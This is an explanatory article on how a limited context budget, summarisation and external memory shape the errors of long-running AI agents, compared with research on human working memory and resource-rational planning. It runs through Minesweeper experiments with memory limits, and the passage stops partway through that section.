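# How bounded working memory shapes the planning and mistakes of long-running AI agents

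## What is working memory in a person and in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving an observation of the result, and choosing again. A long task can run for hours, and its record outgrows what the model can read at one time, so some of the record has to be left out. People face a similar problem with working memory, the small store in which they hold and manipulate information for the current task. Psychologists have been measuring that store since the 1950s, and some of their models are exact enough to predict which mistakes a person will make when a task requires more than the store can hold.

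In an invented but ordinary example, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a test that fails about one time in five. The agent suspects a slow server, raises a timeout from 5 seconds to 30 and reruns the test twenty times. The test still fails, so the agent undoes the change and starts reading other files. After forty files, the accumulated text is too long for the model, so the software around it replaces the first two hours of work with a half-page summary. The summary lists the failing test, the files already read and a suspicion that the problem involves timing. It leaves out the timeout experiment, so when the agent opens the configuration file and finds a timeout of 5 seconds, it raises the timeout to 30 again.

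The second attempt is not foolish, since anyone working from that half page would probably try the same thing. It would be harder to justify if the summary had included the line "raising the timeout did not help" and the agent had raised it anyway. In both cases the agent returns to a dead end, an action or approach that cannot lead to the goal, and an observer can't tell the cases apart from its actions alone. The observer also needs to see the text the model had when it chose. It helps to run the same agent with its full history, the comparison condition in which the software removes nothing from the record.

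Real agents behave somewhat like this. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps that an agent operates through programming calls. At points in each run where a summary was about to replace older text, the researchers restored the same app state several times and let the agent continue from the old text in some copies and from the summary in others. Over the next five actions, the agents with the summary hit more errors and repeated more calls. The experiments do not fully explain why. A summary may omit a fact or misrepresent how far the work has got, or it may contain everything needed but affect the next action less than the original text did.

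### The agent loop and its budget

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The harness, the software around the model, first builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The prompt then becomes a string of tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces more tokens, which are turned back into text that is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

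Writers differ in how they use "agent" and "harness". Bolin applies both words to the same software. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes them because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query. The server can reuse earlier computation to save money, but this gives the model no extra memory. The model's only information about the run so far is the text of the current query, which is its context.

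The technical maximum length of the context is the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of its developer documentation, gives a million tokens for its current models. Nearly everything counts towards the total, including instructions, tool definitions, tool results, images, and the model's own reasoning and output for the turn. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, but an agent that reads whole files and long error logs can fill the window quickly.

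In practice, an agent is often limited by its context budget, the maximum number of tokens that the harness allows, which can be far below the model's context window. Long prompts cost more to process. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as a context grows, so a model's effective capacity (how much of its context it can use correctly) is smaller than its window. Anthropic's *Compaction*, documentation from earlier in 2026, sets summarising to start by default at 150,000 tokens on models with a window of a million. Experiments use much smaller budgets, which matters when comparing their results with commercial products. Min and colleagues, for example, tested budgets from 16,000 tokens down to 2,000.

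A long task does not necessarily need a long context. Chen and colleagues treat three properties as independent: the number of steps in a task, the number of tokens a model can attend to, and whether information persists from one step to another. A harness can carry an agent through hundreds of steps on a short context by condensing the record along the way, though this may lose information the agent needs.

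### Dropping text, summarising it, or storing it elsewhere

The simplest way to stay within a budget is to drop the oldest text first. Chat interfaces sometimes do this on a rolling basis. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective version, in which the server clears old tool results by rule and can leave the rest of the conversation alone. Dropping text requires no extra call to a model and keeps the latest steps word for word. But age is a poor guide to importance. The user's original instructions are usually the oldest text, so a sensible harness protects them.

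Compaction replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary, when the context reaches the budget. In Anthropic's earlier implementation, when the input passes the threshold, the server has the model write a summary, discards everything before it, and continues from there. The default prompt instructs the model to write down anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." A failed timeout experiment would presumably count as a learning, but the prompt does not explicitly mention failed attempts. The current version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, also lets developers request a summary at any point and keep the most recent turns verbatim. *Compaction overview* suggests writing a custom prompt if the default summary leaves out something needed later.

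Min and colleagues write the process as a rule. Let zₜ be the context at step t, aₜ the action the agent takes, oₜ the observation that comes back and B the budget. First the harness joins the new text to the old:

yₜ₊₁ = zₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here ⊕ means placing one text after another. Then the harness checks the length:

zₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ if |yₜ₊₁| ≤ B

zₜ₊₁ = C(yₜ₊₁; B) if |yₜ₊₁| > B

C is the compressor, which can be a model that writes summaries or a procedure that cuts the oldest text. Suppose B is 8,000 tokens and the context holds 7,600. An action and its observation add 900, bringing the total to 8,500. This exceeds B, so the compressor runs and returns, say, 1,200 tokens. The next observation is added to those 1,200.

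When the context fills up again, the compressor works from the 1,200-token summary and whatever has arrived since, without the original text. If the first summary omitted a detail, the agent can recover it only by finding it again, such as by reopening a file or rerunning a test, which takes extra steps. Errors can also build up, since a wrong statement in one summary becomes source material for the next.

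In AppWorld, Min and colleagues found that dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did better only at the tightest budget, where it solved 72.8% of tasks against 42.2% for dropping text. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history. AppWorld lets an agent look up again most of what it has lost, so dropping text does less harm there than usual. The researchers expect summaries to do better when a dropped fact cannot be recovered. The comparison also used only one model.

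Some summaries cannot be inspected. OpenAI's developer guide describes compaction that returns an encrypted item, which carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to read. This may work well for the agent, but researchers without access to the contents cannot check whether the item still includes the failed timeout. They therefore cannot tell whether a repeated mistake came from missing information or from information that the agent had and did not use.

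The remaining option is external memory, which means records kept outside the context, such as files or a searchable log. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of files that the model can create, read, edit and delete. The model automatically receives an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else, along with a warning that its context "might be reset at any moment". For software projects that span several sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log that the model reads at the start of each session and updates at the end. It also advises combining the folder with compaction, so that important facts do not depend on the summary. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can similarly warn a model with a memory tool to save what it needs before its context is summarised.

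A record in external memory has no effect until the agent reads it back. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, make this plain in their notation for an agent's choice:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

The agent draws its action from a probability distribution π that depends on the fixed instructions I, the latest observation oₜ and the retrieved material mₜ. The distribution does not depend directly on the whole store M, so a note about the timeout could sit in a file for the entire run and the agent could still repeat the experiment because it never opened the file.

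### Working memory in people

In 1974, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model of human working memory, which divides it into parts. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes these parts as a phonological loop, which holds what a person hears or repeats silently (such as a phone number), a visuo-spatial sketchpad, which holds images and locations, and a central executive, which directs the processing of both. In 2000, Baddeley added an episodic buffer, which binds information from the different stores. Without rehearsal, the contents of working memory last roughly 15 to 20 seconds. Long-term memory is a much larger store of knowledge and past events, which it can keep for years.

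Most estimates of capacity count chunks, units that a person has learned to treat as one item. "FBI" is one chunk to someone who knows the abbreviation and three letters to someone who doesn't. The famous figure of seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) treats seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. Researchers still disagree about what the limit consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the two main views. One is that memory has about four slots and anything beyond them is lost. The other is that all items share a pool of precision, so each extra item makes the others less precise.

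Estimates of memory span in bits are less reliable. Miller defines one bit as the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A later article, *The Magical Number Seven* (2015), gives a span of around six letters, which is about 28 bits if the letters are random, so the span is not a fixed number of bits. Miller's average of 2.6 bits measures how finely people can judge a single quality such as pitch or loudness, though it is sometimes mistaken for a memory limit. A blog post, *One Minute Every Moment*, gives an estimate of about 2,000 bits, based on a memory champion who learned 630 digits in five minutes. That figure is probably far too high, because five minutes is long enough to store many of the digits in long-term memory.

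Anthropic calls the context window working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, objects that human working memory actively selects and transforms its contents, whereas a standard context window is a passive buffer that the model can only read. The objection seems right about a model on its own, but it is weaker for an agent whose harness lets it write its own summaries and keep its own files, because that agent has some control over what stays in its context.

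Two other differences matter more for predicting mistakes. The first is that text in a context stays word for word, rather than fading after 20 seconds, until compaction removes much of it at once. Theories of gradual decay are therefore probably of little use here, but theories about what to keep in a store that is too small may be very useful. The second difference is in long-term memory. A programmer who wastes an afternoon on a timeout will usually remember it the next morning without having written anything down. An agent's long-term knowledge is in the model's parameters, which are set by training and ordinarily do not change during a run. A new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context, and Anthropic relies on instruction files and saved notes to carry anything over.

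### Why a known limit yields predictions

A resource-rational person or agent makes the best possible use of limited memory, time and computation. This means weighing the value of the results against the resources used in thinking, so a rough plan that takes a minute can be better than a perfect one that takes all day.

This gives predictions because one can calculate the best behaviour under a given limit. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, do this for simple visual memory, such as recalling a colour. They look for the way of storing items that minimises the average severity of errors while keeping the average number of bits preserved about the items within memory's capacity. The solution implies that recall of each item gets less precise as the number of items grows, since they share one capacity, and that an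 item gets a larger share if a cue marks it as likely to be tested. People show both patterns. The reasoning could be circular, because researchers have to infer a person's capacity from the same errors they want to explain. Jakob and Gershman guard against this by fitting their model to one experiment and then applying it to other data without further adjustment. Models of human planning extend the same logic to choosing which future steps to think about.

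With an AI agent, the experimenter sets the budget B directly and can save every context the model received. This allows a sharper test, at least when the summaries are readable. The experimenter can compare how often the agent retries the timeout with how often the best available policy would retry it, given only the half-page summary. Some retries are reasonable under the limit, but if the agent retries much more often than the best policy would, the excess must be partly due to how the model uses the text it still has, not to the budget alone.

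## How much of its context can a model put to use?

Models make more mistakes as their contexts fill, even though the text in a context does not fade, so they may have a working-memory limit short of the context window. Some of the mistakes resemble those of people who are trying to hold too much in mind. The cause matters for judging compaction because researchers usually compare an agent that works from a summary with one that has its full history, and the full history is a weaker standard if the model cannot use all of it.

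### Old values that compete with new ones

A person who has changed their phone number may keep giving out the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference: something learned earlier gets in the way of recalling something learned later. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned a classic experiment on it into a test for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to several keys and then has to give the latest value of each. A very short stream might run:

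tools: plunger; landform: plain; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune

The right answers are "hammer" and "dune". A model that answers "ruler" has found the right key but picked an outdated value. The task requires almost no searching, since the question names the key and the correct value is always the last one. The main experiment used 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each. At 100 values per key, the context contains 46 right answers and 46 × 99 = 4,554 outdated values.

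Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. Length alone does not explain the fall. In one version, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right almost every time with two keys and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Models could also correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream and still be no better at retrieving it.

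Across 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better (p = 0.005), while context window length made no detectable difference (p = 0.886). *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) casts doubt on the effect of size. In a similar test of 39 models, size explained only 6% of the variation, which could easily be chance. This result is also uncertain, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, and Chattaraj and Raj's estimates give GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano the same 2.5 trillion parameters.

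Their scores for individual models are more informative. If A(N) is the percentage of latest values that a model recalls when each key has had N values, its score is the area under the accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

A perfect score is 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and GPT-5 scored 99. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and much cheaper model, scored 126, and o1, OpenAI's first big reasoning model, scored 22. Wang and Sun, who finished testing in May 2025, suggested that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are inherently weak at resisting interference. Claude 4.5 Opus's score makes that hard to believe. Training probably matters a lot, and models released since late 2025 may do better.

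### Memory or misunderstanding?

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In 2-back, the second T in "T K T" is a match. In 2024 Dongyu Gong and two colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5. Its accuracy dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that the model had a capacity of about three items, similar to a person's.

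Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, objected that a model with no memory limit can still fail n-back because it may be doing a different task. To find out which rule each model was following, they had it name the earlier letter as well as judge the match. Given 2-back instructions and a full worked demonstration, Qwen 1.5 14B named the letter one place back almost every time, so its errors were not a measure of its memory. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. In 10-back, which is far beyond most people, it was right 57% of the time, or 72% if the prompt first took it through the easier versions.

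So "about three" described GPT-3.5, and perhaps how well it followed the instructions. But Llama 3.1 70B understood the task and still got worse as n grew. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) looked for the cause of such declines inside 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. All are small or old by current standards, but researchers can inspect and change their internal activity. Gong addressed Hu and Lewis's objection by including the correct answers for all earlier letters in the prompt and checking which rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or harder.

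Gong measured performance by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a model better separates matches from non-matches. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. With no bias towards either answer, that means a fall in accuracy from about 90% to about 60%. The typical error, which people also make, involved a lure, a letter that matches the current one but appeared at the wrong distance. In 2-back, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures from neighbouring positions and 4% of other non-matches.

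A transformer consults earlier text through attention, which gives every earlier position a weight and blends their contents accordingly. The models' errors could arise in two ways. Attention might land on the wrong position, or it might land on the right one while the contents of other positions leak into the decision. When the models missed a true match in 2-back, attention had gone elsewhere in only 16% of cases, and in a smaller share still at 3-back and 4-back. With lures, attention went to the lure, as expected of a mechanism that searches for the current letter wherever it occurs. Yet a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could tell lures from matches almost perfectly, and it correctly labelled 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches in 2-back. The models had encoded where the letter was but made little use of that information in their answers,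 which Gong calls a readout bottleneck.

The stronger evidence comes from intervening. Sharpening the relevant attention raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters the other positions held raised it by 0.60, and it helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. Gong explains the difference with a simple formula:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the signal from the right position. The other letters lower d′ through β, which is negative when lures push the answer towards "match", and through σ_D², the random variation they add. The last term, σ_z², is noise from everything else. With the invented values S = 2, β = −0.4, σ_D = 1 and σ_z = 0.5, d′ is 1.43. Halving the influence of the other letters, so that β = −0.2 and σ_D = 0.5, raises d′ to 2.55. Sharpening a few attention patterns removes only the small part of this influence that passes through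 them. The formula is too simple, because it implies that removing all of the other letters' content should work best, but in the experiment that helped slightly less than removing half.

The intervention requires knowing the right position in advance, so it cannot serve as a repair. It is also unclear whether the same bottleneck exists in models a hundred times larger, although the benefit grew with size up to 14 billion parameters. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They also trained a two-layer transformer to do working-memory tasks perfectly, so the weakness must lie in what general-purpose models have learned rather than in the architecture.

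### Counting instructions

An agent also has to obey many instructions at once. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured how many a model can follow, using rules such as "lake → stone", which tells the model to replace every "lake" in a meaningless string of words with "stone". The rules are independent, and a program can check every replacement. Over 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct. When every word in the text had a rule, it could handle only 18 or 19.

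It would be unfair to compare these numbers with the three to five chunks that Cowan gives for people, because the model has the list of rules in front of it throughout. A person who could also consult the list would be slow, but could probably apply several hundred rules. The test measures how much visible text the model can apply together, and that amount isn't fixed, since it halves with the density of replacements. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asks for up to 500 specified words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them.

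### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests models on work closer to an agent's than word lists and letter streams. It has 15 tasks, and the researchers enlarge each task's environment without changing the request. In one task, the agent has to collect final-exam details from a course website and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. To enlarge the environment, the researchers add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measure its size by the number of tokens an agent would take in if it read everything relevant. The sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 runs at each size. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, for four of the seven models tested.

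| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

These models date from late 2025, so they are about a year old but much closer to today's agents than those in the n-back studies. The steep drop probably exaggerates the effect of a long context, because a bigger environment also means more work. With more courses there are more exams to find, and one slip fails the whole task. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time, however long its context, would complete about 90% of tasks with 10 items and 37% of tasks with 100. At the largest sizes, some failures also come from missing information, because Claude 4.5 Opus had a window of 200,000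 tokens and the harness cut the oldest text when a run exceeded it.

Individual runs show both kinds of failure. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Another looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found nothing suitable and stopped, so it never saw the information it needed.

One comparison suggests that the volume of text is part of the problem. At 128,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues let Claude 4.5 Opus write programs that processed the results of its tool calls outside the context and returned only the outcome. With Anthropic's version of this feature, success rose from 34.0% to 49.3%. The environment was no smaller, but less of it entered the context. Programs are also better at going through every page of a catalogue, so the reduction in text may not explain the whole gain.

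### When a longer record does harm

Language models sometimes do worse when they have more information, whereas an ideal decision-maker never would, because it could ignore whatever is useless. The clearest demonstration is a mental arithmetic task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Models were given a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a set of common words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth 7, the answer is 47.

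The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each step against the total just before it, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. For example, a model that added 7 to a mistaken total of 52 and got 59 was marked correct. Even so, the more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, so the length of the history hardly affected them, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

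Sinha and colleagues plausibly attribute this to training, which teaches a language model to continue text in the most likely way. After a page of incorrect sums, the most likely continuation is another incorrect sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. It may also explain why Gemma 2 27B gave even more 1-back responses in the n-back task after Hu and Lewis filled its early answers with them.

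To update the running total, a model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. Anything older adds nothing useful, and any errors in it do harm. So Sinha and colleagues tried showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and it did better the fewer they showed. An agent hunting for a bug has a harder problem, because it needs to know that raising the timeout failed, which means keeping a record of failure in its context.

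Writing out reasoning before answering, as most current agents do, may not stop past mistakes from lowering a model's accuracy. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason this way, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes, and neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that in small models the effect can be strong enough that an agent repeats a call right after seeing it fail.

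Hard tasks produce both more errors along the way and more failed runs, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that the errors cause the failures. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) controls for difficulty by resuming agents from the same environment state, with the same number of actions left, and changing only the history. Agents succeeded more often with the failed turns removed.

Failed turns can also be worth keeping. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed agents that had already recovered from one error and found that they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or the errors they recovered from first may have been of types that are easier to fix. Deleting a mistake from the history is also dangerous when the mistake has changed something, since removing the record that an agent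 overwrote a file does not restore the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this case in its title. A good summary would presumably keep the lesson and the side effects and leave out the twenty failing test runs.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The analogy with human working memory holds best for interference. In both people and models, similar items compete when one is needed, and either can fail to use an item that is still available. A model's effective capacity therefore depends on what is in its context window. Forty thousand tokens of varied text may be easier to use than four thousand tokens of near-identical test results.

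The idea of a small fixed number of slots does not carry over from people to language models. Capacity changes with the task, the model and the accuracy required, and no figure like Cowan's four has appeared in more than one test. The direction of interference also differs. In experiments on learned pairs, new information usually disrupts people's memory of the old more than the reverse, but all 39 models that Chattaraj and Raj compared recalled the first value of a key better than the latest. With 300 values per key, average accuracy was about 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. An agent with this bias would struggle most with facts that keep changing, such as the current state of a file it has edited thirty times.

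People also have some control over what they forget. In studies Wang and Sun cite, people's recall of the newest item stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, apparently because they detach old values as new ones arrive, and telling them to forget helps. When Wang and Sun told models to forget all earlier updates to a key, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. It worked much better to insert a made-up question and answer partway through the stream, as though the earlier part had been a separate task that was now finished. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

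The trick weakens the influence of everything before the break, including anything the model still needs, so it is not a full solution. But it suggests that a harness may control a model's memory more effectively by changing the context than by asking the model to ignore part of it. Compaction changes the context, so an agent with a good summary could sometimes outperform the same agent with its full history.

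## How do resource-rational models explain human planning under memory limits?

A traveller planning three stops, with ten possible places for each, has 1,000 possible trips, and with six stops there are a million. Nobody compares them all, yet people often make decent plans. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually study this. They treat planning as a search through a decision tree, whose branches are the actions a person could take, and try to work out which branches people examine and when they stop looking.

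Resource-rational models explain both by putting a price on thought. In the simplest version, a good planner maximises

net value = E[reward of the chosen plan] − λn

Here E[…] is the average over all possible outcomes, n is the number of planning steps, and λ is the penalty for each step, in the same units as the reward. The penalty can represent time, effort or anything else that thinking uses up.

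Suppose a traveller has to choose between two roads. Each is worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points with equal probability, and the traveller loses 1 point for checking a road's value. The traveller already knows that road A is worth +5. Checking road B would change the decision only if B were worth +10, which has a probability of 1/4 and would bring in 5 extra points. The check therefore brings in 1.25 points on average, more than the 1 point deducted, so the traveller should make it. If the deduction were 2 points, or if road A were worth +10, the traveller should take road A without checking road B.

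### Deciding what to think about next

Longer plans are harder to analyse, because one step of thought may be worthwhile only for the steps it leads to. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018), deal with this by treating planning itself as a series of decisions. The planner starts with beliefs b about what each place pays. It can work out one more payoff, a computation c that costs λ, or it can stop and take the route that looks best. The two options have these values:

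Q(b, stop) = expected total of the best route, given b

Q(b, c) = −λ + E[value of the best option at b′]

b′ stands for the beliefs after the computation, when the planner again chooses between thinking and stopping. The second formula refers to itself, so Callaway and colleagues solve it backwards, from the point where every payoff is known and stopping is the only sensible option. The result is the best possible planning strategy for a given λ.

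Testing the strategy on people is difficult because thoughts can't be observed directly and many ways of planning lead to the same choice. The researchers therefore used mouse clicks to track planning. Participants saw a map with 12 locations and six three-step routes, and each location hid a payoff of −10, −5, +5 or +10. Before choosing a route, they could click to reveal any payoff for 1 point. Fifty-one people completed 30 of these problems each, and the researchers recorded which payoffs each person revealed and in what order.

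The table compares the optimal strategy with three classic search methods from AI. The last column is a pseudo R², which measures how much better each model predicts the clicks than a model of random clicking does, where 0 is no better and 1 is perfect.

| Strategy | Where it looks next | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Wherever a look is worth most after its cost | 0.115 |
| Best-first | On the route that looks best so far | 0.083 |
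| Breadth-first | At every first step before any second step | 0.064 |
| Depth-first | To the end of one route before starting another | 0.062 |

Callaway and colleagues strengthened the classic methods by letting each one stop once a route looked good enough and give up on routes that looked bad, with both thresholds fitted to the data. The optimal strategy still predicted people's behavior best, though its score of 0.115 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that the map is symmetrical, so several clicks are often equally good and no model can predict which one a person will pick.

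Best-first search came closest because the optimal strategy also explores the most promising route, as people did with 82.1% of their clicks. But best-first search with a fixed threshold keeps the same standard for stopping throughout, whereas the optimal strategy lowers its standard as it learns more, because there is less left to find. People's standards also fell as they clicked, although less regularly.

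People scored 6.54 points per problem, about 70% of the 9.33 that the optimal strategy earned. They lost points almost entirely during the search, since in 98.6% of problems they took the best route given what they had revealed. When they departed from the optimal strategy, they stopped searching too early in 28.3% of cases, stopped too late in 6.3%, and clicked on the wrong location in the rest. They also preferred to look up the first step of a route before the second, even when both were equally informative. In a second experiment, the researchers changed where the large payoffs could be, and people changed their search much as the model predicted.

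### The cost of remembering

The clicking task makes planning visible, but it also removes the need to remember payoffs, because each one stays on the screen once revealed. A person planning in their head has to remember each payoff while working out the next. The model also leaves out this memory limit, since it penalizes every computation but stores the results perfectly.

Some other planning models assume that people keep hundreds of positions in mind, although memory experiments suggest a limit between several bits and a few tens of bits. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question how best to search a tree when memory capacity is limited, rather than when each computation carries a fixed penalty.

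If the only limit on planning is the time and effort it takes, a person with enough time and a large enough reward will find the best plan. Extra time may not help if memory is too small, because each new thought can push out an earlier one.

One way to bring memory in is to charge for it. Patel, Acerbi and Pouget (2020), in *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning*, simulate a planner that remembers the value of each action only roughly, as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Every memory starts out vague, with a standard deviation of σ₀, and the planner pays to sharpen it. In their formula, the charge for one memory comes to

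λ [ln(σ₀/σ) + σ²/(2σ₀²) − 1/2]

Halving the standard deviation adds a penalty of about 0.32λ, and halving it again brings the total to about 0.92λ. The planner therefore does best by keeping precise memories only where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. In a small simulated maze, its reward minus the memory penalty was twice that of a planner that had to remember everything equally precisely. After long training, it remembered little apart from the shortest route. When the goal moved and a shorter path opened, it had to relearn its choices, and traces of the old route persisted.

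Penalizing memory precision does not set a hard limit on it, because a planner can always use more precision if the reward is large enough. People can't increase their precision without limit, and neither can an agent whose harness enforces a context budget.

### A planner that runs out of room

In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), Cheyette, Chen and colleagues apply a model with a fixed memory capacity to Minesweeper, a puzzle on a grid where some squares hide mines and each visible number shows how many neighbouring squares contain one. A player solves the puzzle by combining these clues, and clues in one corner can affect what is possible in another.

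At any moment the model works on a subproblem made up of some unsolved squares and the clues it has considered so far. Its memory buffer lists every arrangement of mines on those squares that fits the clues. When the model considers another clue, it adds any new squares the clue touches, removes arrangements that contradict the clue, and trims the list if it has grown too long.

The length of the list in bits depends on how many arrangements are conceivable and how many remain possible. V squares have 2^V conceivable arrangements, since each square either has a mine or doesn't. If A of them are still possible, the buffer needs

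bits = log₂ C(2^V, A)

where C(2^V, A) is the number of ways to choose A arrangements out of 2^V.

If a Minesweeper clue of 1 touches three unsolved squares, a, b and c, exactly one of them has a mine. That leaves 3 of 8 arrangements, and recording which 3 takes log₂ 56, or 5.8 bits. If a second clue of 1 touches c, d and e, then either c has the only mine, or there is one mine in a or b and another in d or e. That leaves 5 of 32 arrangements, and recording which 5 takes 17.6 bits, about three times as much memory as for the first clue alone.

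Suppose the capacity limit, L, is 14 bits. Three arrangements fit because they need 12.3 bits, but four need 15.1, so neither four nor five fit. The model then drops each arrangement at random, with the smallest probability that brings the list within the limit, about 30% here. If it drops the arrangement with a mine at c, c is safe in all the remaining ones. The model then concludes that c is safe, although both clues allow a mine there. Its logic is sound at every step, and it makes the mistake only because it dropped an arrangement that was still possible.

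Before taking in a clue, the model estimates whether doing so is worthwhile:

Q(continue) = E[information gained − β_O × information forgotten − β_T × time]

Q(start over) = 0

To start over, the model empties the buffer and picks a new clue somewhere on the board. It estimates the value of continuing by simulating what might happen, including what it would probably forget. If that value is negative, starting over is better, and the model usually does so. Another parameter controls how random this choice is.

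The weight β_O corrects for the model counting forgetting as progress. The model measures information gained by how much the list of possibilities shrinks, and the list also shrinks when the model drops possibilities at random. Going from five arrangements to three by forgetting counts as a gain of log₂(5/3), or 0.74 bits, as if the model had ruled two of them out. Setting β_O to 1 exactly cancels this false gain. With β_O set to 0, the planner is overconfident and takes on more than its memory can hold, and it made many more errors in simulations with capacities from 5 to 40 bits. Higher capacities let the model solve more of each board.

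### Minesweeper with and without notes

Cheyette and colleagues tested the idea on people in two experiments that used the same 12 boards. Each board was a seven-by-seven grid with 10 mines and 12 to 19 squares left to solve.

The first experiment recruited 114 people, and the researchers excluded 11 for poor or very hasty play. The game highlighted one unsolved square at a time, and the participant said whether it held a mine. The game then showed the right answer. The answers stayed on the board for half of the participants and disappeared for the other half. Both groups therefore received the same information, but only the first could look back at it.

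On half of the boards, people answered questions about squares in an order that kept the memory load low. On the others, the early questions required considering many possibilities at once. People did worse at the start with this unhelpful order, as the model predicts, and then improved as the board filled up. Hiding the answers made no detectable difference at first (p = 0.36), but people who could not see them fell further behind as a game went on (p < 0.001). This pattern is probably the clearest result in the study, since it can be interpreted without a complicated model and rules out the possibility that one group was simply better at Minesweeper.

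In the second experiment, 55 participants chose their own order. They could see the clues only through a three-by-three-square window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track what each person was considering. Participants averaged 92% accuracy and took about 141 seconds per board.

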